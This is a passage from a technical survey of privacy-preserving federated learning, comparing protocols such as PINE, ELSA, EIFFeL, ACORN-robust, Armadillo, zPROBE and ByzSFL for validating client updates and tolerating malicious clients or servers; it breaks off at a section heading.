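The same technique can prove that the squares of an update's coordinates add up to at most $B^2$, but only modulo the prime $q$, so here too a sum that is too large could wrap around and pass the check. Modular arithmetic has no built-in way to tell small numbers from large ones, so the usual remedy is again to split every coordinate into binary digits.

This requires a lot of communication because the client must share each digit as a full-sized number modulo $q$. Rothblum and colleagues consider updates of length at most 1 with 15 binary digits of precision, so the encoded length is at most $B = 2^{15}$. They choose a $q$ near $2^{64}$, which leaves room to add up millions of updates. Sharing a million coordinates directly takes 8 MB, while sharing their digits adds more than 15 times as much, or over 120 MB.

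### Detecting wrap-around with PINE

PINE, the protocol Rothblum and colleagues propose, does not use the digits of the coordinates. The client first proves that the sum of squares modulo $q$ is at most $B^2$. The true sum is then either at most $B^2$, as it should be, or at least $q$. With the numbers above, the encoded update's length is either at most $2^{15}$ or at least $2^{32}$, so the servers only have to distinguish between lengths that differ by a factor of at least about 131,000.

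PINE uses random projections only to rule out wrap-around, so a crude test is enough and the bound on the update's length remains exact. RiseFL uses them to estimate the length itself, and therefore needs some tolerance around the bound.

The servers draw a random vector $z$ whose entries are $-1$ with probability one quarter, 0 with probability one half and 1 with probability one quarter. The client must prove that

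$$-\alpha B \le \langle z, x \rangle \le \alpha B$$

modulo $q$, for an agreed constant $\alpha$. Since the projection is linear, each server can compute its share without help. The client shares the projection's binary digits and proves that they are digits with the polynomial test.

The oversized vector $(10, 1)$ from the earlier wrap-around example, where the encoded limit was 5, has the projection $10z_1 + z_2$. With $\alpha = 1$, the client passes only if this projection lies between $-5$ and 5. That happens only when $z_1 = 0$, so the client fails half of the time.

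The chance of passing is at most one half for longer vectors too, and there are two cases to consider:

- If some coordinate is larger than $2\alpha B$, fix all the other random entries and look at the sum without that coordinate. If this sum lies inside the interval, adding or subtracting the large coordinate pushes it out, and one of the two happens with probability one half. If it lies outside, it stays there whenever the large coordinate's entry is 0, also with probability one half.
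- If no coordinate is that large, a great many of them must contribute to a sum of squares above $q$. The projection then behaves almost like a draw from a normal distribution that is far wider than the interval, so it rarely lands inside. (With the example settings, this would take at least 67 million parameters.)

Honest clients can also fail. The vector $(3, 4)$ has length exactly 5, but $z = (1, 1)$ and $z = (-1, -1)$ give projections of 7 and $-7$, so the vector fails one time in eight when $\alpha = 1$. An honest update fails with probability at most $2e^{-\alpha^2}$, which is about $2^{-91}$ when $\alpha = 8$.

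Repeating the test with 51 independent vectors reduces a cheating client's chance of passing to at most $2^{-51}$. Each projection has about 20 digits, so the client shares roughly 1,000 digits, compared with 16 million for a million coordinates.

The servers would also learn from a failed test that an honest update lines up unusually well with a particular $z$. PINE can therefore allow a few failures and hide which tests failed. For each projection, the client shares a bit that switches the check on or off, and it proves only that the right number of checks are on. For example, if 56 of 57 projections must pass, the probability that an honest client has too many failures is below $2^{-100}$. If that happens, the client sends nothing. This leaks a tiny amount of information, so the protocol is "statistically" rather than perfectly zero-knowledge.

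### Removing the back-and-forth

The client must commit to its shares before it learns the vectors $z$, and to the digits before it learns the point $r$. Clients that can send only one message must compute these challenges with a hash, but neither server has the whole update, so neither can check a hash of it.

The client therefore hashes each server's data separately, including a random value in each hash, and then hashes the two results together to get the challenge. Each server recomputes the hash of its own data, and the servers exchange these hashes to check the challenge. Without the random values, server 1 could guess an update, subtract its own share to get server 2's, and check the guess against server 2's hash.

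Rothblum and colleagues prove PINE's soundness for the interactive version and warn that designers must allow for the hash when they set the error. The client can retry in private, and $2^{51}$ attempts are probably feasible for an attacker with a lot of hardware. An error of $2^{-100}$ is safer, and it roughly doubles the overhead. The table shows how much data each method adds to plain sharing with $q$ near $2^{64}$:

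| Parameters | Digits for every coordinate | PINE, error $2^{-50}$ | PINE, error $2^{-100}$ | PINE with noisy shares, error $2^{-50}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 1,500% | 17.9% | 35.6% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | over 1,500% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 1,500% | 0.45% | 0.89% | 0.32% |
| 10,000,000 | over 1,500% | 0.13% | 0.26% | 12.6% |

PINE also needs far less computation. At an error of $2^{-50}$, the client performs about 1% as many multiplications as it would using digits for every coordinate. Rothblum and colleagues count operations instead of timing an implementation, so these figures do not measure how long a phone would take.

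### Noisy shares

The last column of the table covers a simpler protocol with a weaker guarantee, which Rothblum and colleagues call differential zero knowledge. The client draws random noise $R$ of limited length, rather than a uniformly random vector, and sends $-R$ to one server and $x + R$ to the other. Each server checks that its share is short. The sum of two short vectors is also short, so the squares cannot wrap around and the client needs no projections.

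The noise cancels in the total, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. But the server that receives $x + R$ learns a little about $x$. The table assumes a privacy parameter of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This means that, apart from a probability of $2^{-50}$, anything this server receives is at most about 1.11 times as likely as it would be if the update were zero. By the standard formula, the noise in each coordinate must then be about 80 times as large as the longest permitted update.

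Rothblum and colleagues consider the weaker guarantee reasonable because the published total is often only differentially private anyway. This argument is stronger for a client that takes part once than for one that takes part in hundreds of rounds, because the small leaks accumulate. Noise of this size also increases the space needed for each number, from eight bytes to nine at ten million parameters, which explains the jump to 12.6%.

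### ELSA

*ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, starts from a different kind of share, which the earlier system Prio+ used. The client splits each coordinate into two bit strings whose exclusive or is the coordinate. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and the client can split it into 110 and 011. Two three-bit strings always have an exclusive or of at most 7, so the servers limit each coordinate without any proof by accepting only short strings.

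However, these shares do not sum to the original value. The strings 110 and 011 stand for 6 and 3, whose sum is 9, not 5. The servers must convert them to additive shares before computing a total, and in Prio+ they do this with a resource-intensive joint protocol.

Much of the cost comes from random numbers with a known relationship, which the servers need both for the conversion and for an L2 bound. To square a shared number $x$, for instance, they use a random $a$ and its square, also in shared form. With $x = 3$ and $a = 40$, $a^2$ is 85 modulo 101. The servers reveal $e = x - a = 64$, which says nothing about $x$ because $a$ is random, and compute

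$$x^2 = a^2 + 2ea + e^2 = 85 + 5120 + 4096 = 9301 \equiv 9.$$

Every term is linear in the shared numbers once $e$ is public. In ELSA, the client supplies $a$ and $a^2$ because one party can generate them with far less work than two parties that must hide them from each other. A dishonest client could shift the result by supplying 86 instead of 85, so the servers test the supplied numbers against a random challenge before using them.

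The client's knowledge also helps protect privacy. In Prio+, a malicious server can send wrong messages during the conversion and learn something from how the errors spread. An ELSA client gives both servers the random numbers they will use, so it can predict the messages they should exchange about its update. It sends them a short digest of those messages, and if one server deviates, the other detects this and stops. The client gains no advantage from this knowledge because it concerns only its own update.

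Rathee and colleagues report that protection against a malicious server adds 7–25% to the running time. Their system was 146 to 305 times as fast as RoFL from start to finish and six to eight times as fast as Prio. They do not compare it with ACORN or RiseFL, which require much less server or client work than RoFL, so the speedup over RoFL overstates the benefit of a second server today.

ELSA and PINE place different demands on clients. An ELSA client must send the servers random numbers, amounting to more than one full-sized number per coordinate. It can send them before it has an update to submit, and clients with poor connections can leave this work to the servers. Rothblum and colleagues object that preparing in advance does not suit anonymous clients that contact the servers only once.

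### When one server is malicious

Both PINE and ELSA protect honest clients' updates from one malicious server, but neither guarantees a correct result in that case. Suppose server 2 publishes $(72, 58)$ instead of $(62, 58)$ in the example at the start. The first coordinate of the sum then decodes to 1.3 instead of 0.3, and server 1 cannot detect the error.

A malicious server can also help a colluding client pass the norm check with an oversized update. The client knows both sets of shares, so it can tell server 2 what to send in each comparison to make the check succeed. Enforcing the norm bound therefore requires both servers to follow the protocol, although privacy requires only one to do so.

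| System | One malicious server: are updates private? | One malicious server: is the result correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Prio | Yes | No |
| Prio+ | No | No |
| PINE | Yes, apart from the small leaks described above | No |
| ELSA | Yes | No |

Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu make the same criticism of Prio, Prio+ and ELSA in *Mario*. They argue that these systems either withstand malicious clients only when the servers follow the protocol, or protect privacy without guaranteeing that the result is correct.

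The privacy guarantee also requires a minimum number of participants. A malicious server could recover one honest client's update by excluding every other honest client, filling the round with accomplices, and subtracting their updates from the total. In ELSA, the other server does not reveal a total that covers too few updates. If up to 100 clients may be accomplices, the minimum must be at least 102 so that every total includes at least two honest updates. The operator has to estimate the number of accomplices, which is difficult when anyone can register.

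Some designs assume that both servers follow the protocol but try to learn what they can. *PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) uses such servers to check a norm bound and to add the noise for differential privacy. If each of 100 clients added its own noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the total would have standard deviation $10\sigma$. If the two servers each add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ instead, the result is about $1.4\sigma$. A curious server could subtract its own noise from the total, so each server adds enough to protect privacy by itself.

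### Anonymous clients with VeilFL

PINE does not hide which clients take part. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) describes a consortium whose members do not want to reveal when they participate, but may eventually need to identify a member that keeps submitting invalid updates.

Each client has a secret number $u$ and a credential for it, issued at registration. In every round, all parties derive a public group element $\hat g$ from a hash of the round's details, and the client submits the pseudonym $\hat g^{u}$. A client that submits twice in one round produces the same pseudonym twice, and the servers discard both submissions. Each round has a different $\hat g$, so nobody can link a client's pseudonyms across rounds.

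The client also encrypts the value $g^u$, which never changes, and proves that it used the same $u$ throughout. The proof covers hashes of both PINE messages, so no one can combine server 1's message from one submission with server 2's message from another.

After a duplicate, or after both servers sign a statement that PINE rejected the update, a committee can decrypt $g^u$. This links the fault to the same client's other faults without identifying the client. A second committee may help recover the client's name only when the public log holds an agreed number of linked faults, because an honest client can exceed the bound by accident.

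The scheme adds 1,248 bytes to each submission. On a laptop, creating a submission took 2.11 milliseconds and checking one took 3.01 milliseconds, or 1.86 milliseconds each in batches of 1,000. These times exclude PINE's own computation, training and network delays. They include hashing the PINE messages, but only for a vector of 1,000 coordinates, so the client would take longer with a model of realistic size.

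VeilFL requires more trust in the servers than PINE does. Outsiders can verify that both servers signed a rejection, but they cannot repeat the check because it depends on private shares. Two dishonest servers could therefore blame an honest client. Mishra and colleagues exclude malicious or colluding servers from their analysis, along with fake registrations and harmful updates that stay within the bound.

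### Standards and deployments

The real-world uses of Prio that Rothblum and colleagues cite are for statistics. Mozilla tested it in 2018 for Firefox telemetry, and Apple and Google described a system in 2021 for analytics on COVID-19 exposure notifications. These systems count events or add up a few numbers per device, so sharing every binary digit is practical.

The standards work also began with statistics. In 2023 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had a draft called Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement, which covers how clients and servers exchange shares and results. A companion draft specifies verifiable distributed aggregation functions, which include the proofs. One of these functions is Prio3, a version of Prio based on the 2019 proof.

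The evidence for model training comes from research code and calculations. Rothblum and colleagues mention dpsa4fl, a 2023 software library that applies Prio to federated learning, but put its communication overhead at 16 times or more. ELSA and VeilFL are prototypes. To train with any of them, an organisation must also find an independent operator for the second server, which Rathee and colleagues leave to the application's developer.

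## Continuing a round when a proof fails or a client disappears

When a client's proof fails, the server should leave out that client's update. If the updates are masked, the server can't simply drop it, because the other clients' masks cancel only if the rejected client's masks stay in the sum.

### How one client can stop a round

In the masking example from the first section, A sends $(7, 68)$, B sends $(24, 11)$ and C sends $(73, 25)$, which add up to $(3, 3)$. Suppose C's range proof fails and the server drops C's vector. The other two vectors add up to $(31, 79)$, which decodes to $(3.1, -2.2)$, but A's and B's updates sum to $(0.4, 0.1)$. The error comes from the masks that A and B share with C, which add up to $(88, 5) + (40, 73) \equiv (27, 78)$ and no longer cancel without C's vector.

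The same thing happens if C's battery dies before it sends anything. A and B hold pieces of C's secrets, which the server can use to rebuild C's masks and subtract $(27, 78)$. The server could also treat a client with a failed proof as a dropout if the client followed the rest of the protocol. But a client that wants to stop the round can hand out useless pieces at the start, or use masks other than those it agreed on with A and B. The server can't trace false masks, such as the 80 that C used instead of 74 in the earlier example, so RoFL and ACORN-detect abandon the round.

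*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes how an honest client can also make ACORN-detect's joint proof about the masks fail. If the client sends its masked update but loses its connection before answering the proof's challenge, the proof fails because the server has already counted the client as a participant. The paper's repair counts only clients that complete both steps. This adds one round trip between the server and the clients, for a total of seven.

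Invalid proofs can also waste the server's time. If a batch check of 1,000 proofs fails, the server learns only that at least one is invalid. If only one is, the server can find it with about 20 more checks by repeatedly splitting the batch in half. The Armadillo software instead checks every proof separately after a batch fails. Since an invalid proof takes almost no effort to produce, the server needs a way to bar clients that keep sending them.

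### EIFFeL: clients check one another

EIFFeL, a 2022 system by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, uses Shamir secret sharing instead of masks. Each client splits its update into shares and distributes them among the other clients. To share a number, the client picks a random polynomial whose value at 0 is that number and gives each recipient the polynomial's value at a different point. If the polynomial has degree $d$, any $d + 1$ values determine it, but $d$ values reveal nothing about the number.

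Suppose A, B and C share their first coordinates, 3, 1 and $-1$, with the polynomials $3 + 20t$, $1 + 50t$ and $100 + 45t$ modulo 101. For simplicity, each client also keeps a share of its own number:

| Number shared | Held by A ($t=1$) | Held by B ($t=2$) | Held by C ($t=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 3 | 23 | 43 | 63 |
| B's 1 | 51 | 0 | 50 |
| C's −1 | 44 | 89 | 33 |
| Sum without C's number | 74 | 43 | 12 |

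If C's update fails its check, everyone leaves out the third row. A then reports 74 and B reports 43. The line through these points has the value $2 \times 74 - 43 = 105 \equiv 4$ at 0, which is the sum of 3 and 1. Nothing from C's update remains to be cancelled.

A round of EIFFeL takes four exchanges. After the setup messages, each client sends the other clients shares of its update and of a proof like Prio's. The other clients check the proof on their shares, as Prio's servers do. They then add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs the total. The proof can cover any rule that a circuit can express, so EIFFeL isn't limited to norm bounds.

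Clients can also lie about the shares they hold. If C reports 13 instead of 12, the three points no longer lie on a line, but the server can't tell which one is wrong. If a fourth client correctly reports 82, three of the four points lie on a line, and the server can discard C's. In general, correcting $m$ false reports takes $d + 1 + 2m$ reports, and hiding the updates from $m$ colluding clients requires $d \ge m$. Malicious clients must therefore make up less than a third of the total, and an even smaller fraction if other clients drop out.

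Ma and colleagues are inconsistent about whether EIFFeL can finish such a round. In their comparison table they report that it can, but in their discussion of related work they group it with protocols that may have to abort. Bell and colleagues also list it as able to handle invalid inputs, which is consistent with the error correction described above.

EIFFeL's main drawback is its traffic. Bell and colleagues extrapolate from the earlier figure of 94 MB per client to 240 GB per client for 1,000 clients and 262,144 coordinates, since traffic grows with the length of the update and the square of the number of clients. By the same scaling, a consortium of ten hospitals would need about 25 MB each for an update of 262,144 coordinates, which any hospital can handle.

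### ACORN-robust: finding the cheater

ACORN-robust keeps the masks but makes clients commit to enough of their secrets that the server can trace a false secret. Each client shares masks with only a few others, called its neighbours. In the configuration Ma and colleagues analyse, each of the 1,000 clients has 40 neighbours.

1. Each pair of neighbours builds a seed from two halves, one chosen by each client. Every client sends the server commitments to its halves. It also splits them into Shamir shares, with further commitments that let the recipients check the shares.
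2. Both neighbours expand the seed into a mask and commit to it. Their commitments must be identical.
3. Each client submits its masked update with the same proofs about the update as in ACORN-detect.
4. If the masks do not add up, the server looks for neighbours whose messages disagree, excludes the cheater, and recovers that client's masks with the help of the others. It repeats this until the remaining masks cancel.

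To use 80 in place of 74, for instance, C could replace the 88 it shares with A by 82, since $-82 - 40 \equiv 80$. But A commits to 88, so the two commitments differ and the server can locate the problem. This comparison would miss matching false commitments from two malicious neighbours, so clients must commit to the shares of their secrets before they learn who their neighbours are. The server may also need several passes to remove everyone who cheated.

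The designer chooses the share $\delta$ of the $n$ clients that the protocol can lose and the share $\alpha$ that may cheat. An honest server is certain to get a valid sum if at most $\alpha n$ clients cheat and at most $(\delta - \alpha)n$ others drop out. With $\delta = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 4\%$, a round of 1,000 clients can still produce a valid sum with up to 40 cheaters and 60 dropouts.

In ACORN-robust, the size of each client's upload is the sum of a term proportional to the length of the update and a term that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of clients. For 1,000 clients and updates of 262,144 coordinates, Bell and colleagues report 1.35 MB per client if 5% of clients are malicious and 5% drop out, compared with 1.03 MB for ACORN-detect. If a third are malicious and a third drop out, ACORN-robust needs 14 MB per client and ACORN-detect needs 1.06 MB.

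Bell and colleagues did not time ACORN-robust, but Ma and colleagues estimated its speed by counting operations. By their estimate, the server takes about 40 seconds to check the commitments to the shares with 1,000 clients. They also calculated that the protocol has a 90% probability of finishing within 9 exchanges if 1% of the 1,000 clients are malicious, 11 if 5% are, and 13 if 10% are.

### Armadillo: a committee that holds the keys

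In Armadillo, each client encrypts its update with a short key and splits the key among a committee of other clients, called decryptors. The server adds the encrypted updates directly, and the decryptors help it recover only the sum of the keys. The server can remove a client by leaving that client's encrypted update and key out of the sums.

For an update $x$, the client picks a random key $s$ and small random errors $e$ and sends

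$$y = M s + e + \Delta x,$$

where $M$ is a public matrix and $\Delta$ is a scale large enough to keep the errors from affecting the result. Without the errors, anyone who could guess enough entries of the update could solve for the key and read the rest.

For a small example modulo 101, let $M$ be the column $(7, 12)$, let the key be a single number, and let $\Delta = 10$. A uses the key 5 and the errors $(1, -2)$, and B uses 9 and $(-1, 1)$:

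| | Update $x$ | $Ms$ | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1) | (35, 60) | (66, 48) |
| B | (1, 2) | (63, 108) | (72, 28) |
| Sum modulo 101 | (4, 1) | (98, 67) | (37, 76) |

The keys add up to 14, which the server uses to compute $(98, 67)$. Subtracting this from $(37, 76)$ leaves $(40, 9)$. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives $(4, 1)$, the correct sum without C. A real key has 256 numbers, however long the update is. One polynomial hides all 256, so each decryptor receives only one number per client.

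The client proves that its update obeys the norm bounds, that it encrypted the update correctly, and that the committed shares all come from one polynomial that contains its key. It could still send a decryptor something other than the share it committed to. If C sends a good share to one decryptor and a bad one to another, the first will include C in its total and the second won't, and the server cannot combine their answers. The decryptors must agree on a list of clients before they add anything up, which takes three exchanges altogether:

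1. Clients send the server their encrypted updates, commitments and proofs, together with a separately encrypted share for each decryptor.
2. The server drops clients whose proofs fail and forwards the remaining shares. Each decryptor opens its shares and compares them with the commitments. If one does not match, the decryptor complains and proves what the encrypted share contained.
3. The server checks the complaints, removes the clients at fault and announces the final list. The decryptors add up the shares of the clients on it, and the server corrects false answers as in EIFFeL.

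A malicious decryptor cannot frame an honest client, because it would have to prove that the client's message contained something else.

The main experiments use 512 decryptors and polynomials of degree 331. At most 75 decryptors (15%) can be malicious, since a larger group might learn something about the keys. To correct $m$ false answers when $r$ decryptors are missing, the server needs $2m + r < 512 - 331 = 181$. With 75 malicious decryptors, it can therefore tolerate up to 30 others being missing. Ma and colleagues calculate that if 5% of all clients are malicious and 5% drop out, a randomly chosen committee of decryptors exceeds these limits with probability $2^{-52}$. If both rates are 10%, they increase the committee to 832 members.

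An ordinary client's computation time and upload size depend on the length of the update and the size of the committee, but not on the number of clients. On a recent laptop processor, a client took about 1.1 seconds and uploaded 166 KB for an update of roughly 1,000 coordinates, and took 15 seconds and uploaded 660 KB for 16,000 coordinates. A decryptor's work grows with the number of clients, but it took only 0.08 seconds for 1,000 clients.

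Ma and colleagues argue that the number of exchanges matters more than computation. In each exchange, the server waits for a fixed time and treats late clients as dropouts. A protocol that can lose 10% of its clients in total can lose about 3.3% in each of three exchanges but only 1.1% in each of nine, so with nine exchanges the server must wait longer each time. In a simulated network with 1,000 clients, the server had to wait 12 seconds per exchange with Armadillo and 22.5–25.5 seconds with ACORN-robust. Armadillo finished in 37–55 seconds and ACORN-robust in at least 203–341 seconds, making Armadillo 3.9 to 8.9 times as fast.

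The simulation favours ACORN-robust by omitting its server computation. The short updates favour Armadillo, because its clients compute for about 1.6 times as long as ACORN-robust's. They also send 32 bytes per coordinate, ten times as much as a packed coordinate in ACORN-detect. At the same rates, an update with 262,144 coordinates would require about four minutes of computation and 8.5 MB of communication per client. The experiments also use only whole-number entries from $-6$ to $6$, whereas Bell and colleagues tested ACORN-detect with 16-bit entries. Ma and colleagues present Armadillo as a system for small models, and the evidence supports only that use.

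### A server that manipulates membership

So far the server has wanted the correct sum. A dishonest server might instead use the rules for removing clients to read somebody's update.

In masking protocols, each client adds a mask of its own to the masks it shares with others. If the client stays, the others help the server rebuild the client's own mask. If it drops out, they help rebuild the shared ones. A server that obtains both can read the update. Suppose A's first coordinate is 3, its shared masks add up to 4 and its own mask is 30, so it sends 37. The server tells B that A is still there and learns the 30, then tells C that A has gone and learns the 4. Subtracting both from 37 leaves 3. (In a real system the server would have to deceive many clients, because each holds only a piece.)

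ACORN-detect counters this with signatures. Each client signs a statement for every neighbour it has included in its masks, and the server forwards these statements. A client releases its pieces only after enough neighbours have also signed that they count it among the survivors.

ACORN-robust is more exposed because the server has to recover all of a cheater's masks, which are enough to read the cheater's update. A server that falsely accuses A can therefore read A's update, so Bell and colleagues prove ACORN-robust secure only for a server that follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues suggest that the server could attach evidence to each accusation, though this would require more communication.

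Armadillo makes the same assumption about the server because a dishonest server could exploit the complaints. It could forward A's encrypted share with a commitment that does not match it. An honest decryptor would then complain, revealing A's share. With enough such complaints, the server could rebuild A's key.

The server could also isolate A by rejecting everyone else. Armadillo's decryptors stop if the server forwards shares from too few clients. With 1,000 clients and limits of 5% each for cheaters and dropouts, the minimum is 900. But the published protocol applies this minimum only before the complaints, so a server that invented complaints could announce a final list containing only A, and the decryptors would hand over A's key. Ma and colleagues don't claim to prevent this attack, but anyone deploying the protocol would do well to apply the minimum to the final list as well.

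Reusing a run identifier in Armadillo can let the server decrypt a client's update, even if the server otherwise follows the protocol. Each encrypted share carries a label with the run's identifier, the client's number and the decryptor's number, so client C can't submit client A's encrypted shares as its own. But if the server restarts, reuses an earlier run's identifier and gives C the number that A had, A's old shares become valid under C's labels. If C then submits them with commitments that do not match, honest decryptors complain and reveal the shares. With enough of these shares, the server can decrypt the encrypted update it kept from A's earlier run. Armadillo therefore requires a new identifier for every run, including a retry after an abort and any other training process that uses the same decryptors.

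### The dispute over RoFL and ACORN-detect

Ma and colleagues also write that RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy against a malicious server without a formal proof. Such a proof usually shows that a simulator, a hypothetical program that knows only the sum of the updates, can produce messages the server can't distinguish from real ones. The real messages therefore reveal nothing beyond the sum.

A malicious server decides which clients count as present after it has seen the masked updates, so the simulator must send those updates before it knows which sum they have to produce. Earlier proofs solve this problem by treating the function that expands seeds into masks as a random table whose entries the simulator can fill in later. For example, if the simulator has sent 37 for client A, made from the number 3 and a mask of 34, and the sum later requires A's number to be 5, the simulator changes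 the mask to 32.

With input validation, the client has also committed to its mask and proved a statement about it, so a simulator that has committed to 34 can't switch to 32 without breaking the commitment. One solution Ma and colleagues mention is to give the simulator a trapdoor that lets it open a commitment to any value. Pedersen commitments have such a trapdoor, the exponent $x$ for which $h = g^x$. The objection therefore concerns a gap in the argument, not a known attack, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out protocols secure against a malicious server.

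Ma and colleagues' claim about ACORN-detect contradicts the 2023 conference paper, in which Bell and colleagues say that the full version, revised that August, formally proves the protocol secure. They say the part about a malicious server closely follows their 2020 proof for secure aggregation without validation, and also relies on the clients' proofs being zero-knowledge. Ma and colleagues list that 2020 proof among those that fill in the table later. The disagreement is therefore about whether the adapted proof deals with the commitments, and an auditor who needs protection against a malicious server should have a cryptographer check that step.

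### When repeating the round is enough

The uploads in this table are for 1,000 clients and 262,144 coordinates. The figures for EIFFeL and Armadillo are extrapolations from smaller tests.

| System | If a client cheats | Malicious clients tolerated | Exchanges | Upload per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Server aborts | None | 6 | 51 MB |
| ACORN-detect | Server aborts | None | 7 | 1.03 MB |
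| EIFFeL | Round continues | Under a third | 4 | 240 GB |
| ACORN-robust | Round continues | Set by the designer; estimates up to a third | 9–13 | 1.35 MB with 5% malicious |
| Armadillo | Round continues | Analysed up to 10% | 3 | 8.5 MB |

Aborting and retrying is attractive with ACORN-detect because its uploads are small, but this works only if malicious clients are very rare. Suppose the server draws 1,000 clients at random for each attempt, and a single malicious client makes the attempt fail. If one client in 10,000 is malicious, 90% of attempts succeed. If one in 1,000 is malicious, the server needs 2.7 attempts on average, and if one in 100 is, it needs about 23,000.

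Drawing new clients doesn't help a consortium whose members all take part in every round, so the server has to find the culprit. This is easy when a client's own proof fails, because the proof is non-interactive and the server can show it to the other members before excluding that client from the next attempt. A false mask in ACORN-detect leaves no such evidence, so the same member could block every attempt. Ten hospitals might identify the culprit by inspecting one another's software, but an app with anonymous users has no similar option.

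A retry can also expose an update if the server learned the sum from the aborted attempt. Suppose it learns $(0.3, 0.3)$ for A, B and C, then repeats the round without A and gets $(0.0, 0.4)$. The difference, $(0.3, -0.1)$, is A's update. In ACORN-detect, the server checks each client's proofs before the clients help it remove the masks, so a failure at that stage reveals no sum. The joint check of the masks comes afterwards, when the server can already compute the sum. C's false mask distorts that sum, but a server working with C can subtract the error. After such a failure, the server should draw an entirely new group of clients, or the clients should add enough noise to hide the difference.

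## Proving that an update agrees with other clients or a reference

A client that reverses A's update $(0.3, -0.1)$ and submits $(-0.3, 0.1)$ passes every norm bound that A passes and cancels A's contribution to the average. A few such clients only slow training. But suppose a quarter of the clients push in the opposite direction to the one the honest clients agree on, and the bound allows updates three times as long as an honest one. The honest clients then move the model forward by $0.75$ and the attackers move it back by $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75$, so the model stops learning.

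A rule that catches this has to compare the update with something. Designers have tried comparing it with the other clients' updates, a reference update that the server computes on data it trusts, and the model's performance on test examples. Because the server can't see the update, the client has to prove the result of the comparison.

### Limits from random clusters

A server that saw every update could take the median of each coordinate and reject clients that are far from it, since a few extreme values barely move a median. But computing the median of hidden numbers means sorting them, which is very slow under encryption. Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022), in *zPROBE*, avoid the sorting by letting the server see averages of small groups:

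1. The server divides the clients at random into clusters and runs secure aggregation in each, which gives it every cluster's average update.
2. For each coordinate $k$, it computes the median $\lambda_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of these averages, and announces the limit $|u_k - \lambda_k| < \eta\,\sigma_k$, where $\eta$ is a constant it chooses.
3. Each client proves that its update $u$ obeys the limit.
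4. The clients that pass take part in a second secure aggregation, which produces the new model.

Suppose nine clients are split into three clusters, and the first coordinates of their updates are $(0.3, 0.1, -0.1)$, $(0.2, 0.0, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.1, 3.0)$. The cluster averages are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, which have a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. With $\eta = 1$, the server accepts values between $-0.48$ and $0.68$, so it rejects only the client with 3.0.

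A client must not be able to change its update once it knows the limit. So in step 1 it receives a tag $M = K + \Delta x$ for each number $x$, while the server keeps $K$ and $\Delta$. To replace 3 with 40, the client would have to add $37\Delta$ to the tag, but it doesn't know $\Delta$. The server could make a valid tag for any number, so no one else, such as an outside auditor, can rely on the proofs.

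The two aggregations carry the same risk as a repeated round, because the server can subtract one total from the other to find a rejected client's update, here $3.9 - 0.9 = 3.0$. If it rejects several clients, it learns only the sum of their updates. Ghodsi and colleagues tested the privacy of the cluster averages and found that reconstructed images became unintelligible with more than four clients per cluster, but their test does not cover this subtraction.

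When there are many attackers, most clusters contain at least one. Ghodsi and colleagues tested 50 clients in seven clusters, with a quarter of the clients malicious. A cluster of seven then has only a 10–13% chance of containing no attackers, so the attackers shift the median. If honest clients submit $u$ and attackers submit $-5u$, a typical cluster average is $0.75u - 0.25 \times 5u = -0.5u$. Honest updates are $1.5u$ away from this average and malicious ones are $4.5u$ away, so a suitable limit can still separate them. Malicious updates closer to the honest ones are harder to separate. In a test with attacks of different strengths, accuracy still fell by 0.2% to 9.8% with the defence in place.

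Like RoFL's shortcut, zPROBE checks only a random sample of coordinates. In the main timing tests the server checked 15, assuming that attackers change at least 30% of the coordinates, which leaves at most a $0.7^{15}$, or about 0.5%, chance of missing them. In RoFL's tests on photographs, changing 10% of the coordinates was enough for a reliable backdoor, and 15 checks would miss that attack about 21% of the time. Checking 51 coordinates would reduce this to about 0.5%.

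Because the sample is small, the client can also prove that it expanded its seeds into the correct masks at the sampled positions. Lycklama and colleagues considered this check far too resource-intensive for a whole update.

### Weights from a reference update

FLTrust, a rule from 2020, needs a server with a small clean dataset. The server trains on it to get a reference update $g^*$ and scores each client by the cosine of the angle between the two updates, replacing negative values by zero:

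$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle u_i, g^*\rangle}{\|u_i\|\,\|g^*\|}\right).$$

It then rescales every update to the length of $g^*$, multiplies it by its score, adds the results and divides by the sum of the scores. For $g^* = (0.2, 0.1)$ this gives:

| Client | Update | Cosine | Rescaled and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.71 | (0.15, −0.05) |
| B | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.80 | (0.08, 0.16) |
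| C, honest | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| C, malicious | (−4.0, 3.0) | −0.45 | (0, 0) |

The combined update is $(0.23, 0.11)/1.51$, or about $(0.15, 0.07)$. The malicious update has no effect, but C's honest update also has none because it is at a right angle to the reference.

To apply this rule to encrypted updates, a server would need fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary calculations on encrypted numbers but is very slow. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the clients do the calculation instead. Each client computes its own score, multiplies its update by the resulting weight, encrypts both the score and the weighted update, and attaches a SNARK proving that it followed the formula. One server checks the proofs and adds up the ciphertexts. A second server, which holds the decryption key, receives only the totals. As in PINE and ELSA, the two servers must not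 collude.

With 19,000 parameters, a round took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds under fully homomorphic encryption. The encryption still makes the uploads large, at 128 MB per client for 304,000 parameters.

An auditor should check whether ByzSFL's proof covers the encryption of the update. Fan and colleagues write that clients prove they encrypted the weighted update correctly, but their detailed protocol lists the reference update as the only public input. If the ciphertexts are missing from the public inputs, C can prove the weight of a harmless vector and encrypt a harmful one. The reported proving time also looks too short for a proof that includes the encryption. It was 8.4 seconds for 304,000 coordinates, whereas the same proof system, Groth16, took 610 seconds for a norm bound on 8,192 coordinates in tests by Lycklama and colleagues.

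### The same weights without a second server

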